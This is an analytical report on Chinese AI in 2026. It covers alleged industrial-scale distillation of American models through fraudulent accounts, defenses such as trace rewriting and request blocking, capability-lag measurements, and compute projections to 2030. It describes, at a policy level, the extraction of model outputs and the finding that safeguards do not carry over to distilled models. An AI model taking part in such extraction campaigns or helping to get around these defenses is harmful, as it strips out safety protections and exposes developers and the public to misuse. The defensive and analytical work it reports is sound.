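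Anthropic says Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on reasoning it had collected. Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying other people's conversations with Claude.

The American government has gone further than Anthropic. In a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They add StepFun to the companies Anthropic had named, and call distillation the "critical core" of Chinese model development.

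The advisory has some problems. It lists Grok 4 and GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but both came out months after V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it excludes the cost of the distilled data. At $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost only $150,000. The objection makes more sense if that cost includes what American companies spent building the models that generated the data.

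China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In response to an earlier accusation, the Chinese Embassy in Washington said Beijing takes intellectual property seriously, TechRadar reports. The start-ups have mostly avoided answering the accusations directly, according to Huxiu.

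The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary, but this doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. The charge of a double standard is harder to dismiss. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's complaint with the company's own agreement to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books.

### What this much data could teach

These amounts are too small to give a model most of its knowledge in pre-training. Even if each exchange produced 20,000 tokens instead of 5,000, Alibaba's total would be only about 9% of V4-Pro's training set, and Moonshot's would be 1.4%.

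These are very large amounts of data for fine-tuning. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to make an ordinary Qwen model good at competition mathematics. Alibaba's exchanges total almost 190 times that number, and DeepSeek allegedly collected 15 times that number in two weeks. That is more than enough to teach a model to plan a long programming task, use tools and check its own work, provided it already knows how to program.

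Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because doing it at scale also requires advanced chips. The claim about chips is weak. By the formula used earlier, fine-tuning K3 on 115 billion tokens would take about 7 × 10^22 operations, or a third of a percent of the estimate for its pre-training. The teacher model generates its outputs on chips that export controls don't reach. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it competes with these companies, and it cited distillation when it called for tighter controls in July (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

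### Experiments on what a student learns

*The Distillation Game* (2026) tests how much a small model can learn from frontier models. It fine-tunes Llama-3.2-3B, which has about three billion parameters, on mathematics solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It also trains a version on only the questions and final answers. The GSM8K dataset contains school word problems, and the MATH dataset contains much harder competition problems.

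| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini's reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude's reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT's reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On the easier problems, the teachers' reasoning raised the student's score by about 50 percentage points more than the answers alone did. On the harder ones, the difference was between one and five points. The student probably lacked the mathematics to follow the harder solutions, which fits the view that distillation works best on top of good pre-training. The untrained student scored below 1% on school problems, which suggests that it often failed to set out its answers properly, so some of the improvement may reflect better presentation more than better mathematics.

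Chinese frontier models are hundreds of times larger than this student, so they could presumably follow much harder solutions. They also start from higher scores and have less to gain from easy solutions.

These tests covered only mathematics, and it is less clear how far the gains extend to other skills. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) distinguishes distilling one skill from distilling a model's general behavior. It treats the first as the greater danger to companies that sell access to their models, because a competitor can use all its queries on one valuable skill. The campaigns Anthropic describes fit that pattern. A student model trained this way could do very well on coding benchmarks but be much weaker at tasks for which its developer collected no examples.

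Anthropic, by contrast, found in its own research that a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. It gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. The original model's safeguards did not transfer to the distilled model.

Researchers have also tested ways to make a teacher model's reasoning less useful to copy. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a method in which the teacher solves problems normally and then rewrites its reasoning. Student models with four and eight billion parameters did worse after training on the rewritten version. Asking the teacher for unhelpful reasoning from the start had little effect, leaving student accuracy within 3% of normal.

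### The crackdown of 2026

Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. *The Distillation Game* suggests that this only partly protects against distillation, since student models learned less from summaries than from full reasoning but still improved. Anthropic has also restricted how users can edit earlier parts of a conversation and blocks requests that look like distillation.

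In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) put the resulting cut in harvested data at around 90 to 99 percent, based on early evidence. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company giving the same range as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens for distillers. The side effects seem small. Some developers had to update their software, and the filters could block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

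A cut of that size may still leave enough exchanges to be useful. It would reduce Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to between 1.5 million and 15 million every three months, well above the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Anthropic found that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected could improve a model significantly. Anthropic can also measure only the distillation it detects.

The American government has mostly issued warnings. In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that foreign companies were using distillation to release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A State Department cable told diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. The September advisory recommended that companies share intelligence and subtly alter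 their models' answers to suspected distillers.

By mid-October, the US government had not responded to distillation by putting any Chinese model developer on the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. It also had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act was still in committee in June, though supporters hoped the accusations against Alibaba would help it advance (Fortune, 2026). The November rule on rented chips has since addressed some of the same issues.

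A few signs suggest that American companies' defenses against distillation work. Zhipu gave up on distilling the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model after the safeguards spoiled its results, and one source partly blamed the delay of GLM-5.5 on American defenses. But Zhipu moved on to other American models, and Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's. One company's defenses will do little to limit distillation if its competitors' models are nearly as good and easier to copy. In mid-November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) still described Chinese use of distillation as broadening.

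### ByteDance and Moonshot

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Huxiu reports that executives have repeated the rule internally while planning much larger models. Neither Anthropic nor the September advisory accuses ByteDance of anything. ByteDance is one of the richest Chinese developers, so its choice doesn't show that a start-up could sustain the same rule.

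It is less clear how much Moonshot's Kimi K3 owes to distillation. Huxiu describes the model as a correction of the company's earlier strategy of catching up through distillation and reinforcement learning, because Moonshot put much more into pre-training. But the American agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

The two accounts are compatible, since a developer can pre-train a larger model and then fine-tune it on answers from another developer's model. Anthropic's figures suggest that Moonshot did both. They show 23 million exchanges in the three months around K3's release, up from the 3.4 million reported in February. The detail about Fable is doubtful, though, because Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that only one distillation case involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and it attributes the attempt on Fable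 it describes to Zhipu.

### Whether Chinese progress would stall

Anthropic claims that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, which is plausible. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development is much harder to believe. Moonshot's pre-training compute grew about sevenfold between K2 and K3, and DeepSeek's about threefold between V3 and V4-Pro. Both companies have also published new model designs that other developers have tested or adopted. The allegedly distilled data could not have replaced that work. EconoTimes points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

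The best estimate of how much distillation helps may be the private one by DeepSeek researchers described earlier, which implies that losing it completely would set them back by another three to six months, far from a stall. This is an informal guess by people who would rather not depend on American models.

Losing access to American models for distillation would hurt most in agentic coding and long reasoning, which the alleged campaigns targeted and which customers pay for. Without a teacher model, a Chinese developer would have to find good solutions through its own reinforcement learning, which takes chips because the model must generate many attempts. American companies' defenses against distillation therefore make the chip shortage worse, and these defenses became stricter only weeks before the government restricted rented chips. If GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 are late or disappointing in 2027,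 it will be hard to tell whether the defenses or the chip restrictions were responsible.

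## Why Chinese models trail by months with far less computing power

In 2026 the best Chinese models trailed the best publicly available American ones by three to eight months, depending on who measured and how. Chinese companies had perhaps a tenth of American companies' compute, which by a simple calculation should have put them almost a year behind.

### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI measures how long Chinese models take to match American scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and finds how long ago the leading American model was last at or below that level. Scores within one point count as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It was never less than four months, and it peaked at 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4.

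Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag of open models, whose parameters (or weights) anyone can download. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. For each model, Raschka counts the days from when a public closed model first scored as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, or about three months.

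The US government's testing center, CAISI, uses a method from exam design. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, so that

probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has an even chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Using 16 benchmarks and 35 models, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's June model was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

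Other measurements cover only hacking skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months in July (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Epoch AI's estimate for October was six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares how well Moonshot's October model and an Anthropic model from June break into simulated computer networks.

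| Source | Models | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | All leading Chinese models, 2023–25 | General | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
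| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Hacking | about 4 months, from release dates |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

### Why the figures differ

Timing explains much of the difference between Raschka's three months and the longer averages. A Chinese model is closest to the frontier on the day it comes out, and its lag then grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in late July and 195 days behind about 100 days later, on November 4. If no other open model overtook K3 in between, the lag over that period averaged 145 days, or nearly five months, although both Moonshot models were only two or three months behind at release.

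The choice of tests matters even more. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then about two months old, on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics. Someone who looked only at mathematics would conclude that there was no lag. But of the other five benchmarks, V4 Pro lost badly on those that require long or unfamiliar work. On PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

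Developers naturally publish the tests on which they do well. DeepSeek's own results put V4 about two months behind, not eight. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that when K3 came out in July, Moonshot's results suggested it had caught up with American models that were one to seven weeks old. K3 also topped a popular ranking for website coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took its headline from results like these. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

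Some of the discrepancy probably comes from training aimed at well-known benchmarks. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't train on it, and V4 and GLM-5.2 both did much worse on it than on a public programming test. But V4 also did badly on a public set of hacking problems, which its developer could have used for training. Another explanation is that the mathematics tests can no longer show how far apart the models are, because the best ones score 95% or more.

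CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it has some interest in finding a large American lead. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced some of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. Its estimate of an eight-month gap therefore deserves more weight than DeepSeek's estimate of two months.

Comparisons of open and closed models give shorter lags than comparisons of countries. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by three months, and its estimate for the first part of 2026 was four months. The seven-month average for China is longer partly because it includes 2023 and early 2024, when Chinese developers were much further behind and the best open models were American.

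All of these figures are less precise than they look. Epoch AI scores Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, at 145, with an uncertainty range of 140 to 153. That range includes American models from early 2025 as well as GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

### What American companies keep to themselves

Public comparisons measure the lag from the date an American company releases a model, which may be months after it trained the model. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Epoch AI found that no Chinese model had beaten o3 by December 2025. The lag was then about eight months from o3's release and about twelve from its announcement, though the version OpenAI released may have been better than the one it announced.

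Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the lag between public releases understates the real lag only if American companies hold their models back for longer. They probably do, because Chinese start-ups need new releases to attract users and investors, while American companies with a lead are under less pressure to release and have more reason to worry about distillation. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A four-month delay before release, as with o3, may be unusually long, but even a two-month delay would turn a three-month lag into a five-month one.

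### From a compute gap to months

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If methods become twice as efficient, the same chips provide twice as much of it. Suppose effective compute at the American frontier grows *g*-fold a year, and a Chinese developer has *k* times less compute but equally good methods:

1. *L* years ago, American developers had g^L times less effective compute than today.
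2. The Chinese developer is level with them when g^L = k.
3. The lag is therefore L = log k ÷ log g.

With a tenfold gap and twelvefold growth, that gives

log 10 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.93 years, or about 11 months

The formula can also convert a lag into a gap. A three-month lag implies a gap of only 12^(3/12) ≈ 1.9-fold, and a seven-month lag implies 12^(7/12) ≈ 4.3-fold.

Twelvefold growth is close to current estimates. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, and Moonshot estimated that a year's work made its methods 2.5 times as efficient, for combined growth of 12.5-fold. DeepSeek's latest models imply faster progress. DeepSeek matched V4-Pro after five months with 45% of the arithmetic. At that rate, efficiency would rise 6.8-fold in a year, and combined growth would be 34-fold. Both efficiency figures come from Chinese companies.

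| Compute gap | Where it comes from | Lag if g = 12.5 | Lag if g = 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | Chips in each country, mid-2026 | 9 months | 7 months |
| 10-fold | Low end of Lin's range | 11 months | 8 months |
| 23-fold | Grok 4 and Kimi K3 | 15 months | 11 months |
| 100-fold | High end of Lin's range | 22 months | 16 months |

Almost every lag predicted in the table is longer than the public lag. Only the predictions that combine the smallest gaps with the fastest growth fit CAISI's figures fairly well. The mismatch may therefore come more from how little anyone knows about *g* than from any Chinese advantage. But if 12.5 is roughly right, something has made up for a good part of the missing compute.

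### What could close the gap

The simplest explanation is that the gap in computing power used for final training runs is smaller than the gap in chips, because American companies use so many of theirs to serve users and run experiments. GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max came out within two months of each other in 2025. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training took 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5 and 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen3-Max. This gap of only 4.4-fold predicts a lag of seven months. Qwen3-Max scored slightly below o3, which was then about five months old.

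This is a good match for such rough numbers, but it is only one pair of models, and Epoch AI isn't confident about how much compute either used. Chinese companies also use most of their chips for work other than final training runs, so the explanation holds only if American companies put an even smaller share of their compute into those runs. OpenAI may have done so with GPT-5, but xAI used about eight times as much compute for Grok 4.

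Reproducing an advance also takes fewer resources than making it first. In the Epoch AI essay *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, working from limited public information. Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and guesses that OpenAI's earlier o1 took ten times as many.

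Ho also points out that a follower who understood a new method immediately would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. That fits the lags at release well, since K3, K3.1 Pro and R1 were all two to four months behind by Raschka's measure. This delay could explain why Chinese developers keep coming close without overtaking. However, Ho doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap in computing power, because American developers copy too and followers still have to run many experiments.

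Distillation benefits the follower more clearly, since a developer can't learn much from a model weaker than its own. Ho thinks it probably reduces the compute needed severalfold, but less than tenfold. One example is Olmo 3, an open American model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other methods that also helped, so the sixfold reduction is an upper limit for distillation.

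As described earlier, DeepSeek researchers estimated that losing distillation would cause a delay of three to six months. At 12.5-fold annual growth, that delay is equivalent to a 1.9- to 3.5-fold difference in compute. This agrees with the previous figure, which is encouraging, though both are informal guesses.

If Chinese models owed a lot to distillation, they should be weaker at tasks American models refuse to do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* presents K3's poor hacking results as support for the distillation allegations. In 41 tests, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. But GLM-5.2 trails by less in hacking (four months) than it does overall (six months). A developer can also improve a model's hacking skills with its own reinforcement learning,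 so these results are weak evidence either way.

Evidence that Chinese engineers get more out of the same compute is harder to find. Epoch AI's data allow one comparison. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b used nearly the same amount of training compute and came out within two weeks of each other in 2025. Alibaba's reasoning version scored 145 and OpenAI's model scored 140, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. OpenAI was also giving its model away, and it released a much better one, GPT-5, two days later.

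Ho argues that many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, came from American companies with plenty of compute. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, credits Moonshot mainly with scaling known methods well, and notes in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* that the company competes with OpenAI and Anthropic using far fewer resources. That is a form of efficiency, but there is little sign that American developers can't scale known methods well too.

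Diminishing returns to scale, another common explanation, can explain why Chinese and American models have such close scores. Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and scored only 2.4 points higher on Epoch AI's index. But if each extra point takes much more compute, American developers also take longer to gain it, so the lag in months doesn't shrink. Diminishing returns shorten the lag only when a test runs out of difficult questions, as the mathematics tests have, or when progress comes from something other than compute.

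The 23-fold compute gap between Grok 4 and K3 also overstates Moonshot's disadvantage, because xAI apparently used its chips inefficiently. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute.

Together, these explanations are more than enough to account for the short lag. Suppose the real gap in computing power is tenfold, the public lag is four months and American companies hold their models back for an extra two. The true lag is then six months, which implies a 3.5-fold gap. The remaining factor of about three is within Ho's range for distillation alone. If the gap in final runs is about fourfold, almost nothing is left to explain, and distillation and copying would mostly be making up for the experiments that Chinese companies lack the computing power to run. The data can't separate these possibilities, but none of them requires Chinese engineers to be several times better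 than American ones.

### Whether the lag has changed since 2024

The lag is much shorter than it was in early 2024, but it hasn't shrunk steadily. By Epoch AI's measure, it dropped from 14 months in May 2024 to as little as four, then grew again in the second half of 2025. The best Chinese score barely changed between July and December of that year, while the best American score rose by about seven points.

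The gap seems to have narrowed again in 2026. CAISI estimated it at eight months in April and six in June. K3 was closer to the frontier at release than R1 had been in January 2025, and K3.1 Pro was closer still. AISI's range for the gap in hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 in July, and in December AISI found that the gap "has broadly held". However, Epoch AI's average for open models rose from three months to four.

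Some older results were worse for Chinese models. METR, a research group, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, based on how long a person would need. According to the discussion under *How far behind are open models*, Kimi K2 Thinking managed 58 minutes in November 2025, about the same as an Anthropic model from February, which is a lag of more than eight months.

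The tests have also become harder. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes the standard benchmarks of 2023 as simple tests, such as multiple-choice questions, while testers now ask models to write programs and attack networks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that AISI found somewhat longer lags on long attacks than on short hacking tasks. If the lag stayed at seven months while the tests became harder in this way, that would be a real improvement.

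Much of the movement in the gap also depends on when a few models came out. Lambert thinks K3 brought open models closer to the frontier than at any time since R1. With so few major releases, the gap can seem to widen or close just because one model came out late or early.

### What a constant lag means

A lag can stay the same in months while the difference in what the models can do keeps growing. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a fit to METR's data puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the gap in task length is

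2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can do 12-hour tasks, the best open one can do tasks of about 7 hours. If the lag stays the same, one more doubling brings these to 24 and 14 hours, and the difference grows from 5 hours to 10. Scaling01 estimates a doubling time of about four months, in which case the same lag means the best closed model can do tasks 2.1 times as long as the best open one can.

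Mozilla also finds that open models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That forecast is unreliable because METR has tested few open models and Mozilla campaigns for open software. Epoch AI's finding of a roughly constant lag is a better guide to recent years.

Chinese developers can keep their lag constant only if their effective compute grows as fast as the American frontier's. If American growth stayed at 12.5-fold a year and Chinese growth fell to sixfold, the lag would lengthen by about three and a half months every year. This could happen even if Chinese companies used their chips as efficiently as before.

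The significance of a lag of a few months may also change. Ho expects American companies to speed up their research increasingly by running more of their own best models, which would put them further ahead in the same amount of time. AISI treats the lag as advance notice to network defenders of when anyone will be able to download a given hacking ability. That notice becomes less useful if each four-month period brings a larger jump in ability.

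## How large Chinese training runs could be by 2030

The largest Chinese training run in early 2030 will probably use between 1.5 × 10^27 and 4.5 × 10^27 operations, depending mostly on American export policy. That is about 70 to 200 times the estimate for Kimi K3's pre-training, but the largest American run at the time will probably be 10 to 80 times larger than the Chinese one. These figures come from a simple calculation, and several of its inputs are guesses.

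### Published projections

Most published forecasts cover how many chips China will have, with little on how many one developer could use in a single run. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) describes an October forecast by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants stricter controls. IFP expects the computing power available to Chinese companies to grow from 4.6 million H100e to 8.8 million in 2027, with chips rented abroad growing from 1 million to 2.8 million of the total. The forecast came a few weeks before the November rule on rented chips, so the rental figure now looks too high. Without rented chips, the 2027 total would be 6 million.

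IFP also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. An earlier IFP paper put the American advantage in AI supercomputing capacity at fivefold. The two figures measure different things, and the gap in training could well be wider than the gap in chips if Chinese companies need most of their chips to serve users, as Lin said.

The most recent forecast, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026), compares the total computing power installed in the United States with the total Chinese companies can use, including rented chips. It considers two American policies. Under the "transactional" policy, Chinese companies may rent chips from large American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, the government enforces its rules on renting and smuggling and stops licensing H200 sales.

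| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese chip production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

Strict controls make a big difference in 2027, but by 2030 Chinese chip production matters about as much as American policy. If production grows quickly, China would be no further behind under strict controls than under the looser policy with weak production. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two.

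Epoch AI's forecast, described earlier, covers only Huawei. It projects about a million H100e with Chinese memory in 2028 and 12 to 18 million in 2030 on optimistic assumptions.

Forecasts from before 2025 are mostly of historical interest. In 2024 the think tank CNAS projected that the largest training runs could reach about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Grok 4 reached about 25 times in July 2025. Fivefold growth a year from there would take the frontier to 1,000 times in late 2027, so the projection has held up well and may prove too cautious. But it was for the frontier in general, and Chinese developers are well below that path.

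In 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* forecast that China would remain well behind the United States in 2027, after counting chips from Chinese production, smuggling and legal imports. That still looks right. Harithas, writing for CSIS the same year, thought China could match American clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 chips, and perhaps a million, before falling behind. No known Chinese training run has used close to that many chips.

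### The calculation for 500,000 H100e

The size of a run depends on how many chips the leading developer has and how many of them it can spare:

training compute = developer's chips × share used in the run × peak speed × utilisation × duration

Suppose a developer has 1.5 million H100e and puts a third of them into one run. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. With 35% utilisation and a run of 100 days:

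1. 1.5 million × 1/3 = 500,000 H100e.
2. 500,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 1.75 × 10^20 useful operations per second.
3. 100 days × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 million seconds.
4. 1.75 × 10^20 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

The utilisation is slightly optimistic, since DeepSeek's V3 and Huawei's Pangu Ultra runs reached only 30–33% on a few thousand chips. Using 8-bit numbers could nearly double the result, but American developers can use them too, so this would hardly affect the comparison between the countries.

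### The largest American run

Epoch AI and EPRI put the power that the largest run will need by 2030 at 4 GW, while Ostrovsky puts it at 10 GW. Nvidia's GB200 racks provide roughly a million H100e per gigawatt, including cooling. If efficiency improves by 40% a year for four years, a gigawatt would power about 3.8 million. The largest American run would then use 15 to 38 million H100e. At the same utilisation and duration as in the Chinese example, they would perform between 5 × 10^28 and 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

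This is a cautious estimate. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run in early 2030 would use about 7 × 10^29 FLOP. But power for the largest runs grows only 2.2-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, which together account for about threefold growth. The rest has to come from changes such as longer runs and lower-precision arithmetic, which developers can't keep extending forever.

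### Three scenarios for China

All three scenarios assume the same Chinese production:

1. Huawei's output from Chinese memory grows steadily from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to a million in 2028, as Epoch AI estimates, and then towards 7 million in 2030. That last figure comes from the cautious version of Epoch AI's 2030 calculation. From 2027 through 2029, Huawei makes about 4 million H100e.
2. Other Chinese chipmakers add half as much again, or 2 million.
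3. Another 1.5 million H100e of chips that China had by the end of 2026 are still useful for training. IFP's current count is higher, at 3.6 million without rented chips, but it covers many H20s and other chips better suited to serving users.

China would then have 7.5 million H100e for training at the start of 2030, before counting any new foreign chips.

We assume the leading developer has 20% of the total, because *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that the largest Chinese cloud company leases a fifth of the country's data center capacity. We guess that the developer would put a third of those chips into one run, since it also needs chips to serve users and run experiments.

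| | Controls tightened | Present leakage continues | Large legal sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese production and existing chips | 7.5 million | 7.5 million | 7.5 million |
| Newly smuggled chips | — | 2.5 million | — |
| Chips rented abroad | — | 3 million | 3 million |
| Legally imported H200s | — | — | 12 million |
| Total H100e | 7.5 million | 13 million | 22.5 million |
| Leading developer's share | 1.5 million | 2.6 million | 4.5 million |
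| Used in one run | 500,000 | 870,000 | 1.5 million |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.5 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 4.5 × 10^27 |
| Range | 4 × 10^26 to 4.5 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^27 to 1.3 × 10^28 |
| Largest American run | 30–80 times larger | 18–44 times larger | 10–26 times larger |

The ranges vary the country's total number of chips and the share used in one training run. The total is 4 to 12 million chips in the first scenario, 8 to 20 million in the second and 15 to 35 million in the third. The share is between a thirtieth and an eighth. A result at either end of a range would need both inputs to be off in the same direction. But the ranges leave out uncertainty in utilisation and duration, which are held fixed.

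**Controls tightened.** The November rule was a step in this direction, and its effects seem to have gone beyond its text. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers the customers had already ordered. On November 23 the Commerce Department also put Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, on the Entity List.

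No government could stop smuggling and renting completely, so this scenario is probably a little too harsh. Even so, a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in early 2030 would mean Chinese runs had grown about 3.4-fold a year since Kimi K3, much slower than the frontier's fivefold.

**Present leakage continues.** Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

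Some signs suggest that smuggling has grown since then. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in public customs records for 2026. At about $400,000 for a server with eight Nvidia B300s, that would buy 220,000 chips, or around 500,000 H100e. Some of those servers may have had no AI chips in them, but customs records also miss a lot of smuggling. The scenario assumes a little over 600,000 H100e a year for four years. It keeps rented capacity at about the level IFP expected for 2027, because it assumes the November rule will stop that capacity from growing much further.

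**Large legal sales.** McGuire considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. Those sales haven't happened. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the American government decided to allow them, less than a third of what Megaspeed alone bought from Nvidia. This scenario therefore starts a year later, with three million sold in 2027 and 4.5 million in each of the next two years, for 12 million in total. It leaves out smuggling, because companies that can buy chips legally have little reason to pay smugglers.

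By the same calculation, the first three million H200s would add only about 6 × 10^26 operations to the largest run, because most would go to other companies or other work. They could add much more if buyers used them mainly for training. McGuire imagined Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance each getting 750,000 in the first year. If one company used all of its chips for a single run, the run would reach 2.3 × 10^27 operations. Adding the 1.1 million chips it would get in the second year would raise that to 5.7 × 10^27.

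The H200 will be an old chip by 2030, so American officials might allow newer ones. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* examined the B30A, a weakened Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from Nvidia's best chips. If the US allowed sales of such chips, the size of Chinese runs would depend more on how much money the companies had.

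### How much memory production matters

With controls tightened, the size of China's largest training run depends almost entirely on how fast Chinese companies increase their output of high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei's production stopped growing after 2028, China would have about 5 million H100e for training at the start of 2030 instead of 7.5 million. The largest run would fall to about 10^27 operations.

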